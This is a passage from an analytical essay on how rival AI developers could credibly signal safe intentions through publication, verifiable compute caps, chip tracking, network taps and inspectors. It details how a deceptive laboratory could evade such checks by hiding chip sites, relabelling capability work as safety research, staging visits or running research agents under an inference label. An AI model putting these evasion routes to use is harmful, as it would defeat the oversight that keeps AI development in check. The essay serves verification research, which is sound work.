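| A full log of experiments and the compute each used | A total to compare with the sender's computing power | Overstate the compute that harmless experiments used, or leave out a second data centre |

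The forms lower in the table are generally harder to fake, except for negative results. It is hard to prove that an experiment failed for the stated reason, and a false report of failure could even steer a rival away from a promising method. Code and data are the first form in the table that a deceiver would have to do real safety research to produce. This matters more as AI systems get better at writing plausible papers, because a rival can rerun the code instead of relying on how convincing the paper is.

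Only the log covers work that the sender did not choose to show. If outsiders know that a laboratory ran 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its log accounts for 6.5 million, the laboratory has to explain the other 700,000. A deceiver could cover the gap by recording a small honesty experiment as a huge one, so the rival should rerun some of the largest entries. But a full log would also show the rival which ideas worked, which failed and what the laboratory was trying next. An honest sender might be unwilling to reveal that much, and no leading developer publishes anything close to a full log.

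### What developers published in 2025 and 2026

Some developers have become more selective about what they publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for them to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* reported that researchers needed several approvals and that some papers had to wait six months. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* added that the company had held back work showing weaker performance by its own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests.

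All of these accounts come from one newspaper's anonymous sources. If they are accurate, the company had ordinary commercial reasons for its rules and need not have been hiding anything about safety. A rival reading DeepMind's papers would still get a flattering and somewhat dated picture, and a six-month wait is long enough to turn publishing a result from a major sacrifice into a minor one, as in the example above.

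Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own models, but outsiders have trouble checking them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that part of the company's February 2026 report relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used its models. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence of the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR had seen some of the private evidence through other work with the company, but a foreign government would have had only the summary. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought control over what outside evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

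Publications also lag behind the systems that a rival fears most. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe worries about models that the two companies had not released. A safety paper about last year's public model is poor evidence about the unreleased ones.

DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many strong models, whereas the leading American companies keep most of theirs private. A rival with the weights can test the model instead of trusting a paper, but it still cannot see how the developer divides its effort or what the developer has withheld. A company may also release weights to win users, so a rival should not assume the release was a sacrifice.

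The two countries' developers look more alike on safety policy. Bucknall and colleagues note that several frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and manage serious risks, and that leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary safety commitments. These promises are not credible signals until somebody checks them. Sheehan describes China's mandatory registration and testing of models as part of the most extensive AI regulation in the world, but Chinese regulators presumably learn much more from those tests than Washington does.

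### What rivals could share at tolerable risk

Bucknall and colleagues asked which areas of technical safety research rivals could work on together. They considered whether joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the sender, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. The table gives their main concern in each area and adds a judgement of what a deceiver would give up by sharing.

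| Area | Main concern | What a deceiver would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims, such as how much compute a training run used | Partners could learn about each other's hardware, or plant a flaw that lets them fake compliance | Little now, but perhaps a lot later, if the method exposes its own cheating |
| Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Partners might bend the standards to suit themselves | Almost nothing |
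| Shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster for safety experiments | Partners could use it for capability research or tamper with it | Some resources, which it might recover through misuse |
| Evaluations | Partners could learn elicitation techniques or national security details | Little, unless it shares its best techniques |

They judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. Protocols are safe to share mainly because they contain what everyone already knows, which also makes them a weak signal. Verification research is more promising because it need not make anyone's AI more powerful, yet a deceiver has reason to fear a method that works. A rival should look closely at a partner that helps design such a method and then refuses to let anyone use it.

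The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it decided to share with the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. Sharing the designs made both countries safer, but the United States gave up so little by doing so that Soviet leaders could infer hardly anything about American aims.

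### How openness changes the race

Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good as long as it does not spill over into other kinds of openness. Outsiders may be especially useful here, because a developer can deceive itself about its AI's safety more easily than about its capabilities. He is more worried about openness in science and code. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors, and the leader has less room to pause. A developer with a three-month lead and six months of safety work left would have to give up its lead or skip some of the work.

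Catching up can also change what the follower does. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model races in which states can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. When the competitors are only moderately hostile, the follower holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Publishing enough to let the follower catch up could therefore remove that restraint.

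Disclosure can affect a race even if it teaches the rival nothing useful, simply by revealing who is ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model this effect, developing a 2022 draft called *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Two states each have a research capability, *x*, and choose a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows them down, so a state's performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The winner deploys the technology and avoids disaster with probability *s*. A disaster harms both states equally. State 1 wins with probability

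*e*^(*mk*₁) ÷ [*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)]

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If state 1's performance is 0.1 higher, it wins 55% of the time when *m* is 2 and over 99% of the time when *m* is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. Public information makes a race between unequal states safer, because neither gains much by cutting corners, but it makes a race between equals more dangerous, because each can see that a little less safety might win it. The overall effect depends on *m*, which measures how strongly a performance lead affects the chance of winning. In their main illustration, secrecy is more dangerous when *m* is below about 6, and public information is more dangerous above that. When *m* is 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

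The danger between evenly matched rivals is easiest to see when even the smallest lead guarantees a win. The leader's safety level then equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is how much a state minds losing to its rival, and it ranges from just above 0 to 1. If enmity is 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.45 chooses a safety level of 0.5, accepting a 50% risk of disaster. A leader ahead by only 0.09 accepts a 90% risk.

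The model takes capabilities as fixed, so a state can learn about its rival without becoming more capable itself. A real paper may reveal something about the sender and also improve the rival's capabilities. If a published training method narrowed the gap from 0.45 to 0.09 in such a race, it would make the sender's intentions more believable but disaster much more likely. A sender can reduce this danger by publishing its safety methods without the scores that reveal how capable its best model is, though the rival will then find the methods harder to judge.

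Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with two Cold War cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, a close second, hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. In the missile race, Nikita Khrushchev boasted of huge production without proving it. American officials believed they were behind and built quickly, then learned in 1961 that they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Both cases fit the model, but they were also part of a much wider rivalry. Nobody knows how to measure *m* for AI.

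### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race when they can see their opponent's progress. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game, and the player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100.

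Each Unsafe choice also increased the risk that a winner would suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the game. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In further analysis, players tended to copy each other. In the simpler models, the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the opponent had done so. In a model that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the association was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

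The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one model, when both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). Without players' first-round choices in the model, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.113). In simpler models, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Readers can judge this because the researchers registered their predictions in May 2024 and reported that the predictions had failed.

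Players saw each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk, and still chose Unsafe often. No group played without this information, so the experiment cannot show whether secrecy would have been better or worse. For a developer sending a signal, the most useful finding is that players tended to copy what they saw. A developer that can show its rival careful work might get some care in return, but if its papers reveal that it is cutting corners, the rival may be encouraged to do the same.

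### Which parts of the claim publication supports

Publishing results is most convincing as evidence that the published work is safety research, especially if the rival can rerun the experiments. This evidence covers only the projects the sender chose to publish, and it is weaker when a result also greatly improves capabilities.

Publishing safety results offers almost no evidence against a hidden capability programme. A full log of experiments could help, but only if someone other than the sender had confirmed how much computing power the sender owned and that it had no other site. Talks between experts do not provide this evidence either. Sheehan expects them to show whether the other side understands a risk and has worked seriously on it, but not to establish its intentions.

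Publishing only partly supports a sender's promise not to turn its results against the rival later. The sender cannot take back a published result, so it loses any exclusive advantage from that result, but it can still stop publishing. Bostrom argues that a policy of openness cannot be a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI if the developer can reverse it. A deceiver could publish freely for years, while its results mattered little, and stop just before the one that would decide the race.

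## Would a cap on compute convince a rival?

A sender can also limit the resources behind its research. Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, and a rival can count chips more easily than it can judge ideas or intentions. If the sender promised to cap the number of chips it uses for capability research, and the rival could verify this, the rival would learn something about work that the sender never publishes. Researchers usually measure stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip, and the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

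### Three possible promises

The sender could limit the compute it uses in any single training run, cap the total compute it uses for capability research, or guarantee safety research a share of its compute.

| Promise | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the largest run | No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Any number of smaller runs and experiments |
| Cap on total capability compute | No more than 20,000 chips on capability research | Hidden chips, and capability research under a safety label |
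| Share for safety | A fifth of all chips for safety research | Growth in the other four fifths |

A ceiling on the largest training run is easy to define but leaves out most research compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP may differ. Still, a developer could probably obey a strict ceiling on its final runs and carry on with much of its capability research.

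Guaranteeing safety research a share of compute doesn't limit capability research. Suppose a laboratory with 100,000 chips gives a fifth of them to safety and uses the other 80,000 for capability research. If it buys 400,000 more and keeps the same split, it can use 400,000 chips for capability research without breaking its promise.

The size of a share also depends on the total it is measured against. Google and Meta own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and divide it among frontier AI, cloud services and other internal uses. It is not clear that their frontier laboratories use even half of it. A fifth of "our compute" could therefore mean very different amounts, and the company would choose which total to use.

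### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

The words "to date" meant that the amount promised stayed fixed while OpenAI kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. If the promise referred to the 2023 figure, it amounted to the equivalent of about 20,600 H100s, which would have been about 5% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 1.2% in 2025. The amount was larger if "secured" also covered chips on order, but outsiders had no way to know whether it did.

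The team apparently did not know how the 20% would be spread over the four years either. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said nobody ever told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or almost nothing until the last year. About half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised amount, however the promise was interpreted, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in 2026 put the team's actual share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

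Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not reply to his questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes struggled for compute. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was insincere in 2023, since a company can make a sincere promise and later give other work priority in its budget. Either way, a rival would have had difficulty checking the promise because nobody had defined it precisely enough. Outsiders learned how little compute the team had received only because people who knew its work talked to reporters.

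### Who would pay for a cap

A cap on the total compute used for capability research is a better signal because it restricts deceivers much more than honest laboratories. Suppose two laboratories have 100,000 chips each and promise to use no more than 20,000 for capability research. The honest one gives up little, since it had other plans for the remaining 80,000, but the deceiver wanted to use all 100,000 for capability research.

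In the running example, being believed is worth 30 to the honest sender and 50 to the deceiver. If the deceiver loses 7 for every 10,000 chips kept from capability research, it loses 56 under the cap and will refuse. The honest sender will accept as long as it loses less than 30 from monitoring and reduced secrecy. But the deceiver would also accept if it could pass off 20,000 chips' worth of capability research as safety research, because it would then lose only 42.

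A cap that the rival can check also makes the rival safer if the signal fails. A deceiver that obeys the cap has only a fifth of the chips it wanted for capability research, whatever its aims. This matters mostly for the second part of the claim, that there is no undisclosed capability research. The cap doesn't stop the sender from using its results against the rival later, and the sender could lift the cap.

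### How a rival could check

According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the rival has to confirm both that the sender uses its declared chips as it says and that it has no undeclared ones.

Either way, the rival needs a count of the chips. Inspectors could visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start doing this immediately if they had access. Timing a chip's replies to signals from servers around the world could also show roughly where it is, since the delay indicates its distance from each server. Today's chips are probably not secure enough for this, because an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

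The supply chain is the best place to look for undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Tracking new chips from the factory is therefore feasible. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, researchers have linked 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect they could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

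The rival then has to distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model. Chips training a large model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a small group of chips can answer users' questions while exchanging little data with other chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the connections between groups. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a link to the outside that is only just fast enough for text. The group can serve customers but can't contribute efficiently to a large training run.

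Power use offers another clue, although Scher and Thiergart doubt it would be reliable against a state trying to disguise its work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses this harder case using measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference and non-AI work, including periods of training hidden within what the operator had declared as serving users.

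Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, would give the rival a record of what went in and out. They are cheap at the edge of a data centre, where traffic is relatively light. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by nacicankaya, puts the upfront cost there at less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Taps on the much heavier traffic between chips are harder to build. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that would process a cluster's traffic for later checking in a way both sides could trust. The paper does not cover undeclared chips.

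With such records, the rival could re-run samples of the declared work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes such a method for customers of AI companies. The provider divides a training job into blocks and records a hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The checker repeats a block from its recorded starting point and compares the results, which need only match within a set tolerance because different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds that the operator should commit to its records before anyone chooses the samples, and that the checks should run on machines with no outside connection.

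A rival can detect large-scale falsification by re-running a small sample of the blocks. If it re-runs a fraction *p* of them and the sender has falsified *n*, the chance of picking at least one false block is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use the same reasoning for spotting tampered devices in a shipment. A rival that checks 1% of blocks has a 95% chance of catching a sender that falsified 300, but only a 39% chance if the sender falsified 50. Re-running a block confirms only what the chips computed, so a sender that trains a stronger model and describes it as a test subject for safety research would pass.

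Finally, the rival may want proof that the sender has wiped the chips' memory, since spare memory could hold a model or data for undeclared work. One approach is to make a machine fill its memory with random data and then return that data, which leaves no room for anything else. Engineers spent about 24 hours trying to wipe one rack and apparently still left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

### How close the methods are to use

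| Check | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Counting declared chips on site | Usable now, given access |
| Chips that prove their location | Need better protection against tampering |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Likely need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access |
| Power and other physical sensors | Unsolved technical problems, including how to predict the power a given job should draw |
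| Network taps | Might fit existing chips, but need suitable devices and ways to analyse the traffic |
| Re-running samples | Needs computers that both sides trust, and tests for code and data designed to fool the check |
| Proof of wiped memory | Early experiments |

The main surveys agree that most of the technology is unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade checks based on chips and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they covered needed years of development, but were more hopeful about the near term because inspectors can often stand in for missing technology. In the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years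 of serious effort. Their conclusion pessimistically assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites and that algorithms will improve quickly.

Work on prototypes has since begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects from 2026. Amodo is building a system that taps the network of a rack of H200 chips and recomputes samples of the work. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted instruments to racks of H100s in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, so a rival would have more reason to trust them than a developer's own demonstration. But both projects work with racks, which are far smaller than a data centre of 100,000 chips, and neither project looks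 for hidden chips.

### The ceilings in a draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose some of the strictest compute caps. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would have covered an existing model.

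The fewer chips it takes to exceed such a ceiling, the harder it would be to enforce. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its rated speed, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and about 80 would get there in a year. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. The draft treaty therefore depends on tracking the chips themselves and would monitor even small clusters.

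Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. At that limit, 10,000 hidden chips would need almost eight years to break it, and 100,000 would need about nine months. A rival could enforce the limit by looking for large sites, but it would permit training runs a thousand times bigger.

Small gaps in the accounting of chip use also matter more under a strict cap. A declared site with 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the rival checks the site and can't account for 2% of those hours, the unexplained 1.44 million chip-hours would be enough for two runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each.

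### Ten thousand hidden chips

Suppose the sender declares 100,000 chips, caps capability research at 20% of them, and secretly uses another 10,000 for that research. Its total stock is only 10% larger than declared, but it has 30,000 chips for capability research instead of 20,000, an increase of 50%. The hidden chips replace only an eighth of the 80,000 it gave up, so a deceiver that cheats on this scale still makes a large sacrifice.

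A state could afford the hidden site. It would cost $400 million, assuming $40,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the building and network. That is less than a tenth of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The site would draw about 10 megawatts, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes, and it would need staff who kept it secret.

The hidden chips also reduce what the deceiver loses under the cap from 56 to 49, just below the 50 that it gains from being believed. Its net gain is then only 1, so a 2% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it, if discovery meant losing the whole 50. A deceiver that could hide 40,000 chips would lose only 28 and would accept the cap unless the chance of discovery was above 44%, but the larger site would be easier to find.

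A site of 10,000 chips is close to the limit of what outsiders can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that it would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. They cite an analysis in which a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single analysis of sites nobody was hiding, and intelligence agencies may detect more. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

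The table shows how confident a rival should be in the sender's honesty after searching for a hidden site and finding nothing, if it started out 30% confident. It assumes that every deceiver that accepts the cap hides a site. In the middle column all senders accept the cap, so only the search provides evidence. In the last column 80% of honest senders accept it but only 40% of deceivers do, because the rest are unwilling to give up so many chips.

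| Chance of finding the site | Confidence if every sender accepts the cap | Confidence if the cap puts off some deceivers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 49% |
| 50% | 46% | 63% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% |
| 97% | 93% | 97% |

The frightened state that needed 92% confidence would require a 96% chance of finding the site in the first case and 93% in the second. Four independent searches, each with a 50% chance of success, would find it 94% of the time. But a government that can hide a site from satellites has probably also thought about the site's electricity records and staff, so the searches would not be fully independent.

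A rival with weaker means of detection could instead allow for the error by assuming that the sender has 30,000 chips on capability research. If the rival could accept that, failing to find a site of this size would matter much less.

### Better algorithms erode a fixed cap

As algorithms improve, developers need less compute for the same result. If the amount needed halved every year, 20,000 chips could do after three years what would have taken 160,000 at the start, more than the sender's whole declared stock. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their ceiling will become more capable over time, potentially much more. Their draft allows for changing the thresholds and bans research towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms.

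Lowering the cap to keep pace makes the cap harder to verify. In the same example, the cap would fall to 2,500 chips after three years, and a hidden site of that size could double the sender's capability research. The site would draw about 2.5 megawatts, well below the level at which the satellite search worked. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as thresholds drop.

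Better algorithms weaken a compute cap over time because they get more capability from the same compute. This is a good reason not to rely on a permanent cap, but it is less of a problem for a cap that both sides review after a year or two. Researchers also need compute to test new algorithms, so a cap on the total compute used for capabilities work should slow these improvements, while a cap on only the largest training run would hardly slow them. If both sides accept the same cap, better algorithms threaten the rival mainly when the sender finds them first and keeps them secret.

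### AI researchers run on inference

A rule that restricts only training would exempt AI agents that do capability research, because running an agent is inference. One claim Amodo hopes to make checkable is that a group of chips does only inference, and a data centre full of agents designing the sender's next model would satisfy it. The agents could also run on the groups of 128 chips with slow outside connections, since an agent that reads and writes text needs little more bandwidth than a customer would.

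According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, which puts inference at around 850,000 H100-equivalents. If a company of that size moved a tenth of its inference compute from customers to AI researchers, the researchers would have 85,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the cap in the example.

The sender could answer this by capping all capability-relevant compute, including the chips that run its own AI researchers. Network taps at the edge of the data centre would help to check the cap, because serving customers sends a steady flow of questions and answers across the boundary, while the laboratory's own agents could keep most of their traffic inside. If the sender declared 50,000 chips for customers and the traffic could account for only 30,000, the rival could ask what the other 20,000 were doing. The traffic wouldn't show whether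 internal agents were working on safety or capabilities, so a cautious rival would want the cap to cover all of them. That would place a heavier burden on an honest laboratory that uses many agents for safety research.

### Safety research needs large models too

Some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers who cannot train or study such models may miss them. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on vast amounts of compute. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods could detect them. A strict cap on compute would have ruled out much of this work. Kahn's reporting suggests that the team did need the compute. One source said that a lack of it held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team did publish one substantial paper.

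Much safety research can use models that already exist, and these experiments need not count towards a cap on new training runs. Training a model stronger than any the sender has is more difficult to exempt, because it advances the sender's capabilities even if everyone involved wants the model only for safety tests. A rival should therefore count that run towards the cap. If the run is important enough, the two sides could agree on an exception in advance, with the rival monitoring the run and seeing the safety results. An honest sender would then lose some speed and privacy but could still do the research. A deceiver could ask for exceptions too, so the rival would have to limit how many it granted.

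## Would admitting inspectors or embedded researchers convince a rival?

Monitoring chips can show a rival how much computing a laboratory did, but somebody still has to judge what the work was for. A sender could let outsiders in to make that judgement. Access looks promising as a signal because it should do little harm to an honest sender, while a deceptive one would be letting in the people most likely to expose the deception.

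How much a deceiver fears inspectors depends on what happens if they catch it. In the running example, being believed is worth 50 to the deceiver. If exposure only meant that the rival still doubted it, the deceiver would be no worse off than if it had refused inspection, so it might as well admit the inspectors. But suppose exposure would bring sabotage or an all-out race, and leave the deceiver 50 worse off than a refusal. If inspectors would catch it with probability *d*, its expected payoff from admitting them is 50(1 − *d*) − 50*d*, or 50 − 100*d*, and it will refuse if *d* is above one half.

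An honest sender also takes a risk, because inspectors may wrongly accuse it or learn ideas that help the rival. If there is a 10% chance of a wrongful accusation, with the same loss of 50, the sender's expected gain falls from 30 to 22. Suppose the inspectors also learn ideas that save the rival four months of work. A sender that fears its rival enough to value each month of lead at 5 would lose another 20, leaving a gain of only 2. If the ideas would save the rival five months, the honest sender would refuse inspectors too.

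### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit their arms mainly because of a trade-off between transparency and security. A deal must be transparent enough that the monitoring state has a good chance of catching cheating, but secure enough that what it learns does not give it too large a military advantage. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If the trade-off is severe, no level of access will satisfy both sides.

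In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while the other watches. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. Let *S* be what the two states save between them by having a deal, and *G* what arming successfully would be worth to the cheat, compared with being punished. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, a deal can hold only if

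[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheat will lose it. The right side is the temptation to cheat. Suppose an attempt costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success, and success is worth 60. The temptation is then 5 (10% of 60, minus 1). If the deal saves 20, the other state has to detect at least 17% of failed attempts. If the deal saves only 10, it has to detect at least 44%.

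A state under suspicion needs to admit inspectors only when spies and satellites can't verify its claim, but admitting them can put its own security at risk. Suppose the deal is worth 40 to the monitoring state, and breaking it to race or attack would be worth 30. If the inspectors' findings raised the value of breaking it to 45, the monitoring state would break it. The suspected state can foresee this and will keep the inspectors out, even if it has nothing to hide.

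Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Saddam's trouble controlling his officials was probably another reason. The most successful agreement between the world wars covered only the building of large warships, which spies could count without permission.

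Inspecting research gives away more than inspecting chips or warships. To judge whether a project is safety research, an inspector needs to know its methods and results, which are also what a rival would most like to copy. Exploiting the layout of a missile base still requires missiles, but an inspector who understands a new training method can start using it as soon as they get home, if their own laboratory has the chips.

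Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why inspections work less well for some technologies than others. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to catch a violation. If the technology is used across much of the economy and the armed forces, a closer look exposes more secrets unrelated to the deal. Frontier AI has both problems, since the same models write office software and help plan military operations.

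Coe and Vaynman's model probably understates the difficulty for AI. Its monitors can miss cheating, but they never mistake compliance for cheating, whereas an inspector could easily mistake a safety team's tests of an AI system's dangerous abilities for capability research. In the model, everyone also learns immediately when a state has succeeded in arming, but a laboratory could keep a breakthrough secret for months.

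### Four ways to let outsiders in

The amount that outsiders see, and the amount that a deceiver can stage, depend on how long they stay and whom they work for.

| Form of access | What outsiders could see | What a deceiver could stage | What an honest sender risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short visit | Selected experiment logs, a few staff interviews, a demonstration of an unreleased model | Nearly everything, given some notice | Little |
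| Standing inspector | Logs and compute allocation over months, and any sudden change in them | The labels and stated purposes of projects | A steady flow of news about its progress |
| Embedded researcher | Code, meetings, daily conversation and unreleased models in use | The work of one team, if it keeps the others apart | Know-how that the researcher can't forget |
| Neutral third party | Any of these, depending on its terms | The same things, and perhaps the choice of a friendly evaluator | Less, provided the third party can keep secrets |

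A laboratory can mislead inspectors most easily during a short visit, because managers can redirect AI agents within hours. With a week's notice, it could pause its capability projects, move their records elsewhere and introduce the visitors to a real safety team.

A longer stay makes disguised work harder to hide. Suppose a deceiver runs disguised capability work on one day in ten. An inspector who reads the complete records of two randomly chosen days has a 19% chance of including at least one of those days. Staying long enough to read 22 days' records raises that chance to 90%. But the inspector may read a record of disguised work without recognising it. If that happens half the time, the chance of catching the work over 22 days falls to 68%.

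An embedded researcher is more likely than an inspector to recognise capabilities work presented as safety research. The institute described earlier trained ever stronger models and called them test subjects for its lie detector, so each run had a safety purpose on paper. A researcher working alongside the team would notice that people talked about the models' exam scores and hardly ever ran the detector. But a rival's scientist in that position would also learn which ideas had worked, and no agreement could take that knowledge back.

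None of these arrangements can show what a sender will do with its results in five years. But a standing inspector or embedded researcher could notice when the work changed, giving the rival some of the warning time that Jervis valued. The sender could expel them before they noticed a change. The expulsion would also be a warning, but it might come only days before the sender stopped caring what the rival thought.

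If a neutral third party does the inspection, the rival learns only the conclusion and not the sender's ideas, but it has to trust the third party. Suppose the rival starts out 30% confident that the sender is honest, and inspectors catch deceivers 90% of the time and never accuse honest senders. If the rival sent its own inspectors, a clean report would raise its confidence to 81%. If it used a third party and thought there was a 30% chance that the third party would clear any sender, honest or not, the same report would raise its confidence only to 54%.

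A third party that holds several laboratories' secrets is also an attractive target for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

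### Employees who talk

Staff may know about a project that no inspector has heard of. Suppose 200 people know about such a project, and each has a 1% chance of telling an outsider within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them talks is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18%.

Inspectors can raise the odds that an insider reveals a secret by giving insiders someone to tell. If private interviews raised each person's chance of talking from 1% to 3%, a secret shared by 20 people would have a 46% chance of coming out. A rival that began the year 30% confident in the sender's honesty and heard nothing would end it 44% confident, compared with 34% without the interviews.

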